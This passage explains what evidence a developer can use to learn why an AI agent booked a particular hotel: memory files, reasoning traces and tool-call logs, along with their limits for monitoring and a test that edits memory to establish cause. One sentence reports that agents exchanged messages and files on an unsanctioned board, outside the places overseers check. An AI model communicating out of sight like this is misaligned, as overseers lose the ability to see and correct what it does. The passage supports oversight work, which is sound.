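Suppose the agent books the Station Hotel and the developer wants to know why. Three kinds of record could help:

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Memory file and its versions | What the agent had saved, and when | The agent may not have used it |
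| Reasoning trace | Reasons the model wrote down before it acted | The developer may see only a summary, or nothing |
| Log of tool calls | What the agent opened, wrote and sent | It contains actions without reasons |

Feng and colleagues found that models often recall a saved preference without acting on it. Finding "The user prefers the Station Hotel" in the file is therefore weak evidence on its own that the line caused the booking.

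A reasoning trace is closer to the decision and might mention the note. But OpenAI hides the trace from developers, and Anthropic provides a summary that can omit the relevant sentence. Even a readable trace, such as DeepSeek's, may leave out something that influenced the model. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the traces of GPT-6 Astra were less monitorable, meaning less useful for checking the model's behaviour.

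In Managed Agents, the session's event log records each tool call the agent makes to read or write a memory file. The developer could use it to confirm that the agent opened `york_wedding.md` just before it chose the hotel. If a harness loads a file automatically at the start of a session, as Claude Code does with MEMORY.md, no such tool call appears.

All these records cover only the places overseers know to check. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

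Readable notes have a clear advantage as evidence because the developer can change them and see what happens. Cloos and colleagues did this on their simulated island by deleting single beliefs from agents' files. The developer could run the hotel request several times with the line about the Station Hotel and several times without it. If the agent usually chose the hotel only when the line was present, the line was probably responsible. Anthropic's encrypted traces don't allow this kind of test because the service rejects altered traces.

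The test requires the old text of the file and the transcript, both of which a developer has to erase after a deletion request. Redaction preserves only part of this evidence. An investigator could still see that the agent had changed the file on November 9, but couldn't restore the missing sentence and run the request again to test whether the uncle's illness had influenced the choice of hotel.
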